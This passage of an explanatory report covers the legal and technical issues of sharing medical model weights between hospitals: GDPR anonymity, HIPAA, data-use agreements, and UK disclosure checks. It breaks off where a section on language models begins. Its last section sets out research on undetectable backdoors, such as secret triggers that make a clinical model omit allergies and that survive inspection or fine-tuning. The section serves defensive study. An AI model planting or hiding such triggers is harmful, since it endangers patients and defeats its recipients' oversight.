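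A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the weights, and the likelihood of obtaining such data from the model's answers, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. National authorities decide this case by case, considering every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the technology and what else they know. A few models cannot count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice to imitate it.

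The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a good average result is not enough. A model could resist attacks on the data of thousands of patients and still fail the test because of one patient with a rare disease. The family-practice model would almost certainly fail it.

Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only a company's own employees can use than of one that anybody can download. A model that A sends only to B falls between the two. To support a claim of anonymity, EDPB guidance suggests that A should be able to produce several kinds of evidence:

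- how it chose its training data, what personal data it removed, and whether it used differential privacy or similar methods
- audits or code reviews showing that its engineers did what they had planned
- tests against known attacks, including membership inference and the reproduction of training text, with details of who ran them and how
- risk assessments, the advice of its data protection officer, and whatever it told recipients about the remaining risks

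None of this is conclusive, because a model that resists one attack may not resist another. But if an authority can't confirm from the documents that A took effective measures, it may find that A breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. B should ask for the same documents, since it can't run most of these tests without A's notes.

The opinion does not analyze the stricter rules for sensitive data, which include health records. The GDPR prohibits using such data unless a specific exception applies. A therefore needs both an exception and an ordinary legal basis, and so does B if the weights contain patients' data.

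### Hamburg's case that language models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It argued that language models store no personal data, so the GDPR does not cover merely keeping one on a server. The GDPR does cover training on personal data, as well as a system's inputs and outputs. Patients could therefore ask a hospital to correct or erase what a chatbot wrote about them, but would have no rights over the weights. By the same logic, A would not disclose personal data by sending the file.

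Hamburg's argument starts with how these models process text. Software splits the text into tokens, and training captures how the tokens relate to each other. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is information about anyone, and the model learns only that "ller" often follows "Mü". This is accurate, but it doesn't show that a model stores no personal data. Medical notes also consist of letters that individually aren't information about anyone. Whether a model stores personal data depends on whether its weights favor a particular sequence of tokens strongly enough to reproduce it, as the family-practice model's weights did.

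The Hamburg authority adds that no key can restore a model's training data the way a key restores an encrypted file. That is true of the training data as a whole, but recovering a single patient's record can be enough to harm her. The law firm Vischer, in *Language models with and without personal data*, treats the prompt as the key. On this view, whether a model contains personal data depends, for each use, on whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that retrieves it.

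Hamburg also compares tokens with data that the EU's Court of Justice has recognized as personal, such as exam answers, internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a token, each of these points to a particular person or to something that person owns. But the comparison should be with the passage the model produces, and a passage from a patient's notes is plainly about that patient.

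Hamburg DPA makes a stronger point when it warns that a model can produce text matching its training data by coincidence, and that only someone with the training data can check. A can check because it has the notes, but B can't. The EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data extracted from a model, so a false diagnosis attached to a real woman could still be personal data.

Under the Court's case law, people are not identifiable if identifying them would be illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. In one attack on a commercial model, the queries cost only $200. Hamburg replies that this leaves out the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the answers with nine terabytes of text. This is a reasonable point about general models trained on much of the web, but it is weaker for the models that hospitals exchange, which developers have often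 fine-tuned on a small collection of notes. An employee of B could take a minute to ask such a model for a note about a named patient, but would not know whether the answer was true.

Hamburg also argues that an attacker who defeats a developer's safeguards may be breaking German criminal law. But B has its own copy of the weights and may have no safeguards to defeat. A's contract with B could forbid extraction, and the EDPB considers legal safeguards and restricted access when it assesses how likely extraction is, but an employee could still ignore the ban.

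Hamburg's conclusion is therefore reasonable for a model from which nobody can realistically extract a record, but not for all language models. Hamburg presented its paper as a contribution to debate, whereas the EDPB expects national authorities to take "utmost account" of its opinion. The two agree on some precautions, and Hamburg still tells organizations that run a model on their own machines to protect it against extraction.

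### When A can identify patients and B cannot

The same weights could be personal data for A and anonymous for B. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar difference between a sender and a recipient in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. It had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them.

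The Court ruled that coded data of this kind is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform commenters about who would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could.

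The case was about comments, not weights, and about the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does. If courts apply the same reasoning to models, A can't avoid its duties by showing that B can't identify anyone. If the weights contain records that A can link to patients, A would have to tell those patients about B and have a legal basis for sending the file. B might have no GDPR duties for the weights, but it would still have them for its own patients' records.

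B's position is less secure than Deloitte's, though. The SRB kept the information that linked codes to names, but if A left names in its notes, the weights may have stored names and diagnoses together. B could then identify patients without anything further from A. B's own records also make extraction easier if the hospitals are in the same city and share some patients.

B could hold the weights as anonymous data and still take on GDPR duties by sharing them with a company that knows who A's patients are. Tech Policy Press' *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* notes that, under the ruling, data that is anonymous for one organization may become personal when it reaches a recipient who can identify people, and that it then also becomes personal, indirectly, for the organization that passed it on. Posting the weights online would be riskier, because B couldn't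 know who would download them.

The EDPB has since accepted, in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), that whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The final version will replace guidance from 2014, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under Opinion 28/2024, authorities should use the 2014 guidance when they assess models, so the test for weights may change too. Public consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026.

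### The proposed change to the EU definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the GDPR's definition of personal data depend explicitly on who holds the information. According to the explanation accompanying the change, quoted in a Council of the EU (2026) working document, information would not be personal data for an organization that lacks "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person.

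The change is not law, and national governments oppose it. On October 21, 2026, they agreed on a joint position on the wider package, the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

The European Parliament must settle its position before negotiations on the final text can begin. Its lead negotiators left the definition of personal data out of their draft report in June, and members then filed more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Barczentewicz (2026), in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expected no position before February 2027. Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand,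 one of the lead negotiators, opposes changing the definition.

Barczentewicz supports the change but thinks its practical importance is easy to overstate, because the EDPB now accepts that the holder's position matters. Critics, including the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor, fear that it would narrow the law too far. The change might matter most to B when it shares the weights. Tech Policy Press points out that the proposal appears to omit the part of the Court's ruling about recipients who can identify people. B could then argue that the weights remained anonymous for it, regardless of who received them next.

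### De-identification under US law

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most healthcare providers and insurers, along with companies that handle patient records for them. It restricts how they use and disclose identifiable health information, but not information they have properly de-identified. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe the two ways to de-identify information under HIPAA.

Under the more common method, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 categories of identifiers, including telephone numbers, record numbers and any date about a patient more exact than a year. It must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone, alone or combined with other information. Even if A removed every name, as it told B, a note with an admission date would not qualify as de-identified.

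Safe Harbor suits records better than models. A can remove the identifiers from its notes before training, but if it trains on identifiable notes, it can't find and delete the 18 categories of identifiers in the weights afterwards. Even a hospital that removed the identifiers properly might not meet the second condition. If the model reproduces a patient's unusual history closely enough for somebody to recognize her, the hospital may know that the remaining information can identify her. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider it legally unclear how this condition applies to leaks from models.

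Under guidance that the US health department published in 2012, a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies about re-identifying people. By analogy, A could know that language models memorize text and still meet the condition. It would be much harder for A to deny actual knowledge if a test showed that its own model had revealed a patient's identity. Unfortunately, this gives hospitals a reason not to test their models for leaks, since they may lose the protection if they find one.

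Under the other method, Expert Determination, ignorance is no such advantage, because a qualified expert must find, and document, that the risk of identification is very small. The relevant risk is that an "anticipated recipient" could identify someone by combining the data with other information reasonably available to that recipient, so the result can depend on who gets the data, much as in *EDPS v SRB*. An expert could attack A's model using what B's staff are likely to know and, if the attacks fail, approve it for B alone. If A later wanted to publish the weights, the expert would have to consider a much larger group of possible attackers. Expert Determination is the more realistic method for a model trained on identifiable notes.

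### Receiving a model that somebody trained unlawfully

Suppose B learns that A had no right to train on its patients' notes. Hamburg's data protection authority would hold only A responsible for the training, and B could keep using the model. The EDPB is stricter and distinguishes three scenarios.

| Does the model still contain personal data? | Who uses it? | Effect of the unlawful training on later use |
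|---|---|---|
| Yes | The developer | May make later use unlawful, depending on the case |
| Yes | A recipient | Depends on the case, including whether the recipient made an "appropriate assessment" |
| No, because the developer made it anonymous | Either | None, as far as the GDPR is concerned |

The recipient should assess whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. This includes finding out where the data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found against the developer. Authorities may expect a more detailed assessment when the risk to the people in the training data is greater, so a model trained on medical notes calls for a thorough check. If the model is part of a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, the system's provider must declare that it complies with data protection law. Authorities can take that declaration into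 account, but it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

B can search for regulators' decisions and ask A which legal basis A used, but it can't check whether A's patients received proper notice. The EDPB asks for an appropriate assessment rather than certainty, so B should keep a record of its questions and A's answers. B should ask the same questions about any earlier models this one was built from.

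Anonymity separates B's use of the model from A's wrongdoing. A needs to support its claim that the model is anonymous with the evidence described earlier, and even then regulators can penalize A for the training itself.

Penalties range from a fine to an order to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model. An authority must choose a proportionate measure, and may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If A has to erase a patient's data, it may also have to notify B. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, bars the use of unlawfully processed data.

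US regulators have made companies delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and any models it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

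For these orders, it was enough that the company had used the data to develop the model, whether or not anyone could extract a photo or a child's record from the weights. The FTC could therefore order a company to delete a model that is anonymous under the EDPB's test.

An FTC order binds the company that the FTC pursued, but it can affect others. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid's 2023 settlement over facial recognition in its shops required it to tell third parties to delete the images and any algorithms they had developed from them. If A were under a similar order, B might have to give up both A's model and its own fine-tuned version, or dispute whether it had to. The FTC has little power over nonprofits, which include most US hospitals, so B is more likely to face this with a model from a company.

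### Whether weights contain copies of creative works

A related question in copyright law is whether weights contain a copy of a work used in training. Two courts gave opposite answers a week apart in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a photo agency took the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion to the High Court in London. Getty dropped its claim about the model's training because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy", which Stability had imported into the UK by offering the weights for download. The court accepted that an intangible object, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But it ruled that Stable Diffusion was not one, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

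In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which OpenAI's models had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Regional Court in Munich ruled that the weights themselves contained copies of the lyrics, even though they held them only as probabilities, because a user could make the lyrics readable again. The court also held that the legal exception for text and data mining did not cover this kind of memorization.

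The rulings differ partly because GEMA could show that the models output the lyrics, whereas Getty's remaining claim did not depend on the model reproducing particular photographs. The London court's reasoning is closer to Hamburg's, and the Munich court's is closer to the EDPB's.

Neither ruling decides whether weights are personal data. Copyright protects the wording of a medical note but not the diagnosis in it, and the rights usually belong to the doctor or the hospital, not the patient. If a model reveals only that a woman was in a dataset of HIV patients, it discloses her HIV status without copying any protected text. A model that reproduces a medical textbook may infringe copyright without revealing anything about a patient.

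Copyright could still affect B directly. On the Munich court's reasoning, a German hospital that downloads weights containing memorized text also copies that text, even if it never prompts the model to produce the text. The Munich judgment was not final when the court issued it, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal. B should therefore check for later decisions before relying on either ruling.

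## What medical data agreements say about models

Even where data protection law treats weights as anonymous, a contract may restrict what their holder can do with them. Researchers who get sensitive records from a medical database usually sign a data use agreement that limits what they can do with the records. Many also cover derivatives, meaning things researchers make from the records. If weights count as a derivative, the same limits apply to them. A researcher barred from emailing a patient's genome to a colleague would then also be barred from emailing a model trained on it, even if nobody could extract the genome from the model.

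Such an agreement can affect hospital B even if B never signed it. If hospital A fine-tuned a model on a restricted database, A can't give B permission it never had. B therefore needs to know what terms apply to weights trained on the databases behind its model, because those terms differ a great deal between databases.

### The NIH rule for genomic models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps controlled-access databases of genomic data from many of the studies it funds. Researchers apply for access, name their collaborators and sign a Data Use Certification. They then become "Approved Users", who may not pass the data or any "Data Derivatives" to anyone not named in the application without NIH's written approval.

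NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) applied this agreement to AI on March 28, 2025. NIH now considers generative models that Approved Users develop from the data, "including model parameters", to be Data Derivatives. Until it issues further guidance, four rules apply:

- Researchers may train a generative model on the data if NIH has approved that use.
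- They may share the model only with collaborators who are also Approved Users.
- They may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can ask to renew an expiring project and go on using it.
- They may not enter the data into public AI tools, such as a chatbot run by another company.

Suppose A trained a generative model on these genomes and wanted to send it to B. B's researchers would have to be collaborators on the project and have NIH's approval to use the data. When the project closed, A would have to destroy the weights. A scientist who doubted A's published results a year later could apply for the same data and train a new model, but could not examine A's model.

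The rule applies regardless of how much training data a particular model leaks. NIH made no exception for models trained with differential privacy, so a model with a strong mathematical privacy guarantee is treated the same as one that reproduces its training data. The notice also covers only generative models, which leaves out a classifier that predicts disease from the same genomes, although classifiers can also reveal who was in their training data. The general clause on derivatives might still cover a classifier, but this is unclear from the notice.

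### The guidance NIH promised

Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the restriction as a temporary pause. NIH asked about the risks of leaks from generative models, the privacy technologies that might reduce them, and other measures that might help. It accepted comments until July 16, 2025.

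In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on controlled access. The draft lists 11 types of data that need protection, including genomic data, personal health data and images of the face or head. Its requirements do not mention AI models, but if NIH adopted the list and kept treating models as derivatives, the limits on sharing weights could spread well beyond genomics.

The draft comes closest to the problem in a passage on imputation servers. These fill in missing parts of a person's genetic data by comparing the data with a reference panel built from other people's genomes. Users upload their own data and get results back, but never receive the panel. NIH currently allows these servers only in limited circumstances, and asked whether Approved Users should be able to run them. Those users would have to protect the panel against known attacks, meet NIH's security standards,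 and have a federal agency fund or operate the server. A generative model behind a similar service would raise many of the same issues, so these conditions may indicate what NIH could accept for models.

NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* contains 142 responses to the December draft. The earliest came from researchers who objected to the cost of the security standards, especially for institutions with little money. In its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association urged NIH to base its rules on the risk in each case instead of the type of data. It also wanted the policy to explicitly support reproducible AI development, and asked whether secure environments and federated analysis would satisfy the requirements.

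NIH does not appear to have issued final guidance on models. As of August 2026, it was still promising "future guidance" in its March 2025 notice. Researchers who planned around a short pause have waited more than 20 months, and those whose projects have ended must renew them or delete their models.

### PhysioNet and Vivli

PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC records from Boston, is less restrictive. Researchers complete training in research ethics and sign an agreement before they can download the records. PhysioNet asks them to treat any model they train on restricted records as sensitive, and to share it through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the records. Lehman and Johnson released Clinical-T5 this way.

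The reasoning is that anyone who can download the weights could also have downloaded the notes, so an approved user who extracted a passage from Clinical-T5 would learn little that she could not have read in the original. Keeping the weights available also lets later researchers test the model its makers described, which NIH's deletion rule prevents.

PhysioNet's approach still depends on researchers following the rules. ClinicalBERT, a language model that other researchers trained on MIMIC notes in 2019, is on Hugging Face, where anyone can download it without completing a training course or signing an agreement. A hospital that fine-tuned ClinicalBERT might never learn that PhysioNet has terms for such models. Even if PhysioNet objected now, it could not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

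Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical trial data, is stricter than PhysioNet about what researchers may export. They may not export models trained on identifiable data, or on de-identified data that someone could still link to a person using a code. They may export only "traditional" models, such as lasso regression. This rule is simple to administer, but a model's type is only a rough guide to its risk. A support vector machine is also a traditional model, yet it stores some of its training records in the model file.

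### How UK reviewers check a model

British secure research environments had long checked tables and graphs before releasing them. But when researchers interviewed staff at 14 British and 6 foreign environments, they found that none had a mature process for checking models. A later project, GRAIMATTER, developed a set of checks, which appeared in DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022).

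The project distinguished between making the model safe to release and controlling who can query it. A model that fails the release checks might still be useful on a secure server that limits who can send questions and how many. The researchers and the environment's staff should choose between these options before training starts, because the choice affects the training. Staff should also set aside some patient records that the researchers never see.

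When the researchers ask to take the weights out, DARE UK recommends that a reviewer:

1. Goes through a risk checklist and a description of the model's inputs.
2. Runs the model on the records set aside, to confirm that it performs as the researchers expect.
3. Checks that the file is much smaller than the training data, so that it can't simply contain all of them.
4. Reads the training code for signs that somebody has hidden records in the weights.
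5. Confirms that the file type is on an approved list.
6. Attacks the model, using the training records and the records set aside, to see whether it reveals who was in the training data or what their missing details were.
7. Looks at the results for the most exposed patients as well as the average, and compares them with limits agreed with the organization responsible for the data.

If the model passes, the environment keeps a copy of the software that produced it and adds the release to a public register.

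The size check works poorly for large language models. The 378,035 family-practice notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used would take up about 1.9 gigabytes if each were 5,000 characters long. A model with 9 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 18 gigabytes, so its file is bigger than the notes even if nobody has hidden anything in it. An adapter would pass the check easily but might still store the most sensitive sentences.

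The attacks are the most informative step, and a software package called SACRO-ML automates them. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, describe how it warns researchers about risky settings before training and attacks the finished model afterwards. One of its attacks, the likelihood ratio attack, relies on reference models trained on similar data. In the standard version, each reference model learns from a random half of the records, so about half of the models have seen any given patient. The reviewer measures how well the model under review fits that patient's record, and calculates

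Λ = p(fit | record in training data) / p(fit | record not in training data)

The reference models show what fit to expect in each case. A large Λ suggests that the patient was in the training data. The reviewer, unlike B, can check this against the list of patients.

Computing time rises with the number of reference models. In the attestation experiment of Chantasantitam and colleagues, fine-tuning an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model took about 268 minutes, so training 64 reference adapters one after another at that speed would take about 12 days. DARE UK recommended that environments charge researchers for such work and share experts, since few environments can employ their own.

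### From a checklist to RELEASE-AI

The GRAIMATTER checks come mostly at the end of a project, when a model that fails them may mean months of wasted work. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) spreads the responsibility over six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Its framework, RELEASE-AI, has 28 practical statements. Each assigns a task to a role, such as the researcher or the environment's operator, and specifies whether they must, should or could do it. The framework sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would cause, so a small model of appointment times need not go through the same process as a language model trained on psychiatric notes.

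*Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), an earlier poster on the framework, explains that staff can begin by agreeing with the project team which of a few groups the model belongs to, based on what it produces rather than which algorithm trained it. If the model stores training records, the team can anonymize the records before training, or the research environment can keep the model and let trusted users query it. Staff run simulated attacks on models in groups whose risk they can't judge by inspection.

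Environments differ over who should test a model. GRAIMATTER wanted the environment's staff to attack the model with records the researchers had never seen. Eastern England SDE has published a procedure for researchers to assess their own models. Researchers know their model best, but they also want to publish it, so a hospital that receives the model should ask whether anyone independent has repeated the tests.

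### What reviewers have not settled

Reviewers have no agreed standard for how much leakage is too much. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, trace part of the difficulty to the way staff classify statistics. Staff treat the coefficients of an ordinary regression as "safe" because each one summarizes everybody in the data and practically never reveals one person. Model weights are also numbers estimated from all the records, but a model may have millions of them, tuned to make accurate predictions about individuals, and some models keep training records inside the file.

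Reviewers also disagree about what counts as disclosure. A reconstructed scan may differ from the original in every pixel and still show a tumor so unusual that the patient's doctors would recognize it. Computer scientists tend to measure how often an attacker guesses correctly. Staff who check statistics often apply a stricter standard, under which nobody should believe they have identified a patient, even wrongly. Ritchie and colleagues explain that data providers fear losing public trust if people think a leak has happened. A model that writes clinical notes could rarely meet the stricter standard, because it can generate a convincing fictional patient who resembles a real one.

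A test can also be too weak to find a leak. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of an attack that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. On 1,000 training records, it should produce about one flag by chance. A reviewer would need at least four flags to be reasonably confident of a leak, since chance alone produces that many only about 2% of the time. If the model exposed two patients and the attack caught both, the total would reach four only about a quarter of the time. The reviewer would usually pass the model, even though European regulators require the risk to be insignificant for every patient.

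Brännvall and colleagues therefore want developers of these tests to validate them the way laboratories validate blood tests. Developers would run each test on models with a known leak and report the test's bias, its uncertainty and the smallest leak it can detect. GRAIMATTER asked for confidence intervals where possible, but the paper describing SACRO-ML does not report them. For now, staff at Dundee's secure environment assess the risk that a model contains individual records instead of looking for definite proof, according to HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*.

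### Foresight and the permission to train

A model can cause a dispute even if it never leaves the secure environment where it was trained. A team led by researchers at University College London trained a national version of Foresight, a model that predicts the next events in a patient's medical history. They started from Meta's open language model Llama 2 and trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment on de-identified records of about 57 million people. The records covered roughly 10 billion events, such as hospital visits and vaccinations, between 2018 and 2023.

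The researchers argued that a model trained on the records of nearly everyone in England would work better for people with rare diseases and for minorities, whom smaller datasets often leave out. It might also predict complications early enough for doctors to prevent them. The researchers had removed names and other direct identifiers from the records. Only approved researchers could use the model, and the NHS kept control of both the records and the weights.

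Doctors' representatives objected to the project's use of family doctors' records, which NHS England had collected during the pandemic for research on COVID-19. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had consulted it about training an AI model on the records. Family doctors are legally responsible for their patients' records, and the committee wanted to know whether the training went beyond the purpose for which doctors had shared the data. It asked NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project in June 2025.

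The researchers answered that Foresight was COVID-19 research because they were studying how the pandemic had affected patients' health. That is a reasonable description of the study but not of the model, because the same weights that predict a heart attack after COVID-19 can predict one in a patient who never had it. An agreement that limits a study's purpose doesn't necessarily limit what the resulting model can do, so it also needs to cover later uses of the weights.

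The privacy group medConfidential argued that the model almost certainly contained patient data and should never leave the environment, and that patients should have had a say. Removing identifiers does little for patients who object to the research itself, because the national opt-out generally doesn't apply to de-identified data.

None of the checks described above would have prevented this dispute. Even if a reviewer had found that Foresight leaked nothing, the doctors would still have asked who had permitted the training. But keeping the weights inside the environment limited the consequences, because NHS England could stop all work on the model with one decision and delete it if the objections proved justified. If the team had posted the weights online, a pause would have had little effect.

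### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation, which took effect in March 2025, will apply a single export rule across EU member states. It will let researchers apply to use health records held across the EU for purposes that include training and testing algorithms. A public authority called a health data access body will decide on their requests, and researchers will work in secure environments. Most of the rules on research use will apply from March 2029.

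Under Article 73(2), as Brännvall and colleagues explain, that body reviews each download request so that only non-personal data leaves the environment. A researcher may train a model on identifiable records inside the environment, but may export the weights only if they are anonymous.

How strict this will be depends partly on who receives the model. European regulators now accept that information can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another. According to Brännvall and colleagues, a reviewer can consider what the recipient could do with the model if that recipient is known and has comparable security, but has to consider what anyone could do with it if the model is released to the public. B might therefore get a model that the reviewer would refuse to publish, if B ran it in its own secure environment. Access bodies have yet to show whether they will accept this reasoning.

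Finland's health data authority, Findata, has applicants fill in a questionnaire about how they built a model and how they intend to use it, and one of its many questions covers attack testing. Such a questionnaire may be enough for a simple regression trained on thousands of patients, but for a language model trained on clinical notes it would leave out the best evidence available, which is the results of attacks the reviewer could run with the training records on hand.

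### Writing the model into an agreement

NIH's Data Use Certification works as a template because every applicant signs the same terms. NIH specified that a model includes its parameters, which ruled out the argument that a file of numbers is only a research result. But the wording leaves several cases uncertain. An adapter is presumably covered because it consists of parameters, but a model trained to imitate another model's answers may not be, because it inherits none of that model's weights.

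A and B could avoid such arguments by defining three things in their own data use agreement:

- The model: the architecture, the weights and any other files needed to run it.
- The weights: every checkpoint and adapter, and every copy, including quantized and merged versions.
- Descendants: any model whose training started from these weights or used their outputs as examples.

If the agreement doesn't define descendants, B could fine-tune the model for an hour and claim that the result, which would have a different hash, is a new model outside the agreement. A definition would extend A's restrictions to the fine-tuned model, which also contains information from B's patients. If the agreement ends, A could hardly ask B to return that model, because doing so would disclose B's patients' data, so a duty to delete it is more workable.

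DARE UK recommends a license for everyone who uses a model from a secure environment, even if the developers release it as open source. The license should state the permitted purpose and forbid attempts to extract personal data. Researchers should also promise to report changes in how they use the model, such as putting it into a commercial product. Similar terms for Foresight could have stated whether a model trained for COVID-19 research could later be used for other purposes, but only if the family doctors had agreed to those terms first.

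### Reproducible research and weights that nobody can recall

The strongest argument against blanket bans on releasing trained models is that they prevent other scientists from checking the work. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) makes this objection to secure environments that let researchers train models but not take them out. A published accuracy figure means less if nobody outside the environment can test the model on other patients. Bans also prevent hospitals with few records from starting with another hospital's model, the way Toronto started with Stanford's.

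The case for bans is that a release is permanent. Brännvall and colleagues point out that a provider who keeps a model on its own server can respond to a new attack by tightening access, retraining the model or shutting it down. Nobody can do this for weights on other people's computers. A model might pass every test known in 2026 and fail one invented in 2028. Genomic data make this worse because a person's genome doesn't change and also reveals something about their relatives.

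This justifies limits on who receives the weights, but it doesn't justify NIH's rule that researchers delete them. Storing a model with its training data, under the same security, exposes patients to little extra risk, since anyone who broke in could take the training data too. NIH could keep finished models in its controlled-access databases and let new Approved Users test them there, much as PhysioNet does. Other scientists could then check the original results, and NIH would know who had access to every model.

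A query service would help hospitals that can't get approval, but attackers can learn something even from a service that returns only a category, such as "high risk". They can also get around query limits by opening more accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite one AI company that found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models in order to imitate them. A service for a few hundred identified clinicians would be much harder to abuse in this way, and its operator could still switch it off.

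With a query service, B would give up white-box access and depend on A to keep the service running. If B needs the weights, the best arrangement is for A's reviewer to test them against the training records before release, and for B to keep them in an environment where it can control and record every use.

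## Why inspecting weights cannot prove a model clean

Hospital B has the weights, so it can read every number in the model. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network this is not enough to find whatever hospital A, or somebody before A, may have hidden there, even with unlimited computing power. Their proofs do not cover an ordinary language model like the one A sent, but nobody has a way to certify such a model as clean by inspection either.

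### What counts as a backdoor

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor as a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger. A's model might leave out a patient's allergies whenever the notes contain a particular odd phrase, so anyone who knows the phrase could choose when the model fails. On all other notes, it would work as well as an unmodified model.

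Nobody controls an ordinary error in this way. The model may omit an allergy because a doctor misspelled the drug, but the next misspelling may cause no error.

A shortcut that a model learns by accident is a little like a planted trigger, but its failures are more predictable. For example, a model that learned to look for allergies only where A's doctors record them will fail on B's notes if B's doctors record them elsewhere. Because the failure depends on a common feature of B's notes, a test on B's own patients would probably reveal it.

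The weights do not record anyone's intentions, however. If B discovered that the model ignores allergies after a certain phrase, B might not be able to tell whether someone planted that behavior or the model learned it as an odd shortcut. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor more broadly, as any procedure that picks, with hostile intent, one of the many models that can reach the same accuracy on a task.

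### Two meanings of "undetectable"

A test for backdoors takes a model and either flags it or passes it. To judge the test, researchers compare how often it flags altered models with how often it flags clean ones from the honest training procedure:

advantage = | Pr[flag, given an altered model] − Pr[flag, given a clean model] |

A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and a useless one has an advantage of 0.

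A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one more than negligibly better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A slower test might still find the backdoor, but for a large model it could take too long to be practical. Such claims, like claims that encryption is secure, assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

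A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test, however much computing it uses, can tell altered models from clean ones much better than chance. The total variation distance between the altered and clean models measures how well the best possible test can do. If the distance is 0.1 and half of all models are altered, that test classifies 55% of them correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

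Both definitions also depend on what the test can access. White-box undetectability is much harder for an attacker to achieve than black-box undetectability, because a white-box test can examine the weights as well as the outputs.

### What the 2022 proofs established

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, and sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor.

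The black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The maker can use a key to slightly change any input and get the output it wants, but nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Seeing examples of changed inputs does not help an outsider produce new ones.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that anyone with the weights can easily discover this kind of backdoor, so B is better placed to find one than a user with black-box access.

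The white-box result covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, which apply a trained rule to fixed random transformations of the input, and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. For both, no efficient test can tell altered models from clean ones, even if it uses the weights and the training data. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for the one-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

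Goldwasser and Kim's team also examined what a recipient could do without detecting anything:

- The recipient could train the model further, as B plans to do. But the team proved that backdoors of the black-box kind can survive further training, and left the question open for the white-box kind.
- The recipient could add random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the recipient knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and a maker who expects the noise can prepare for it.
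- The recipient could demand proof of how the maker trained the model. Such a proof, like the attestations described earlier, would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the program and the data.

### The extension to language models

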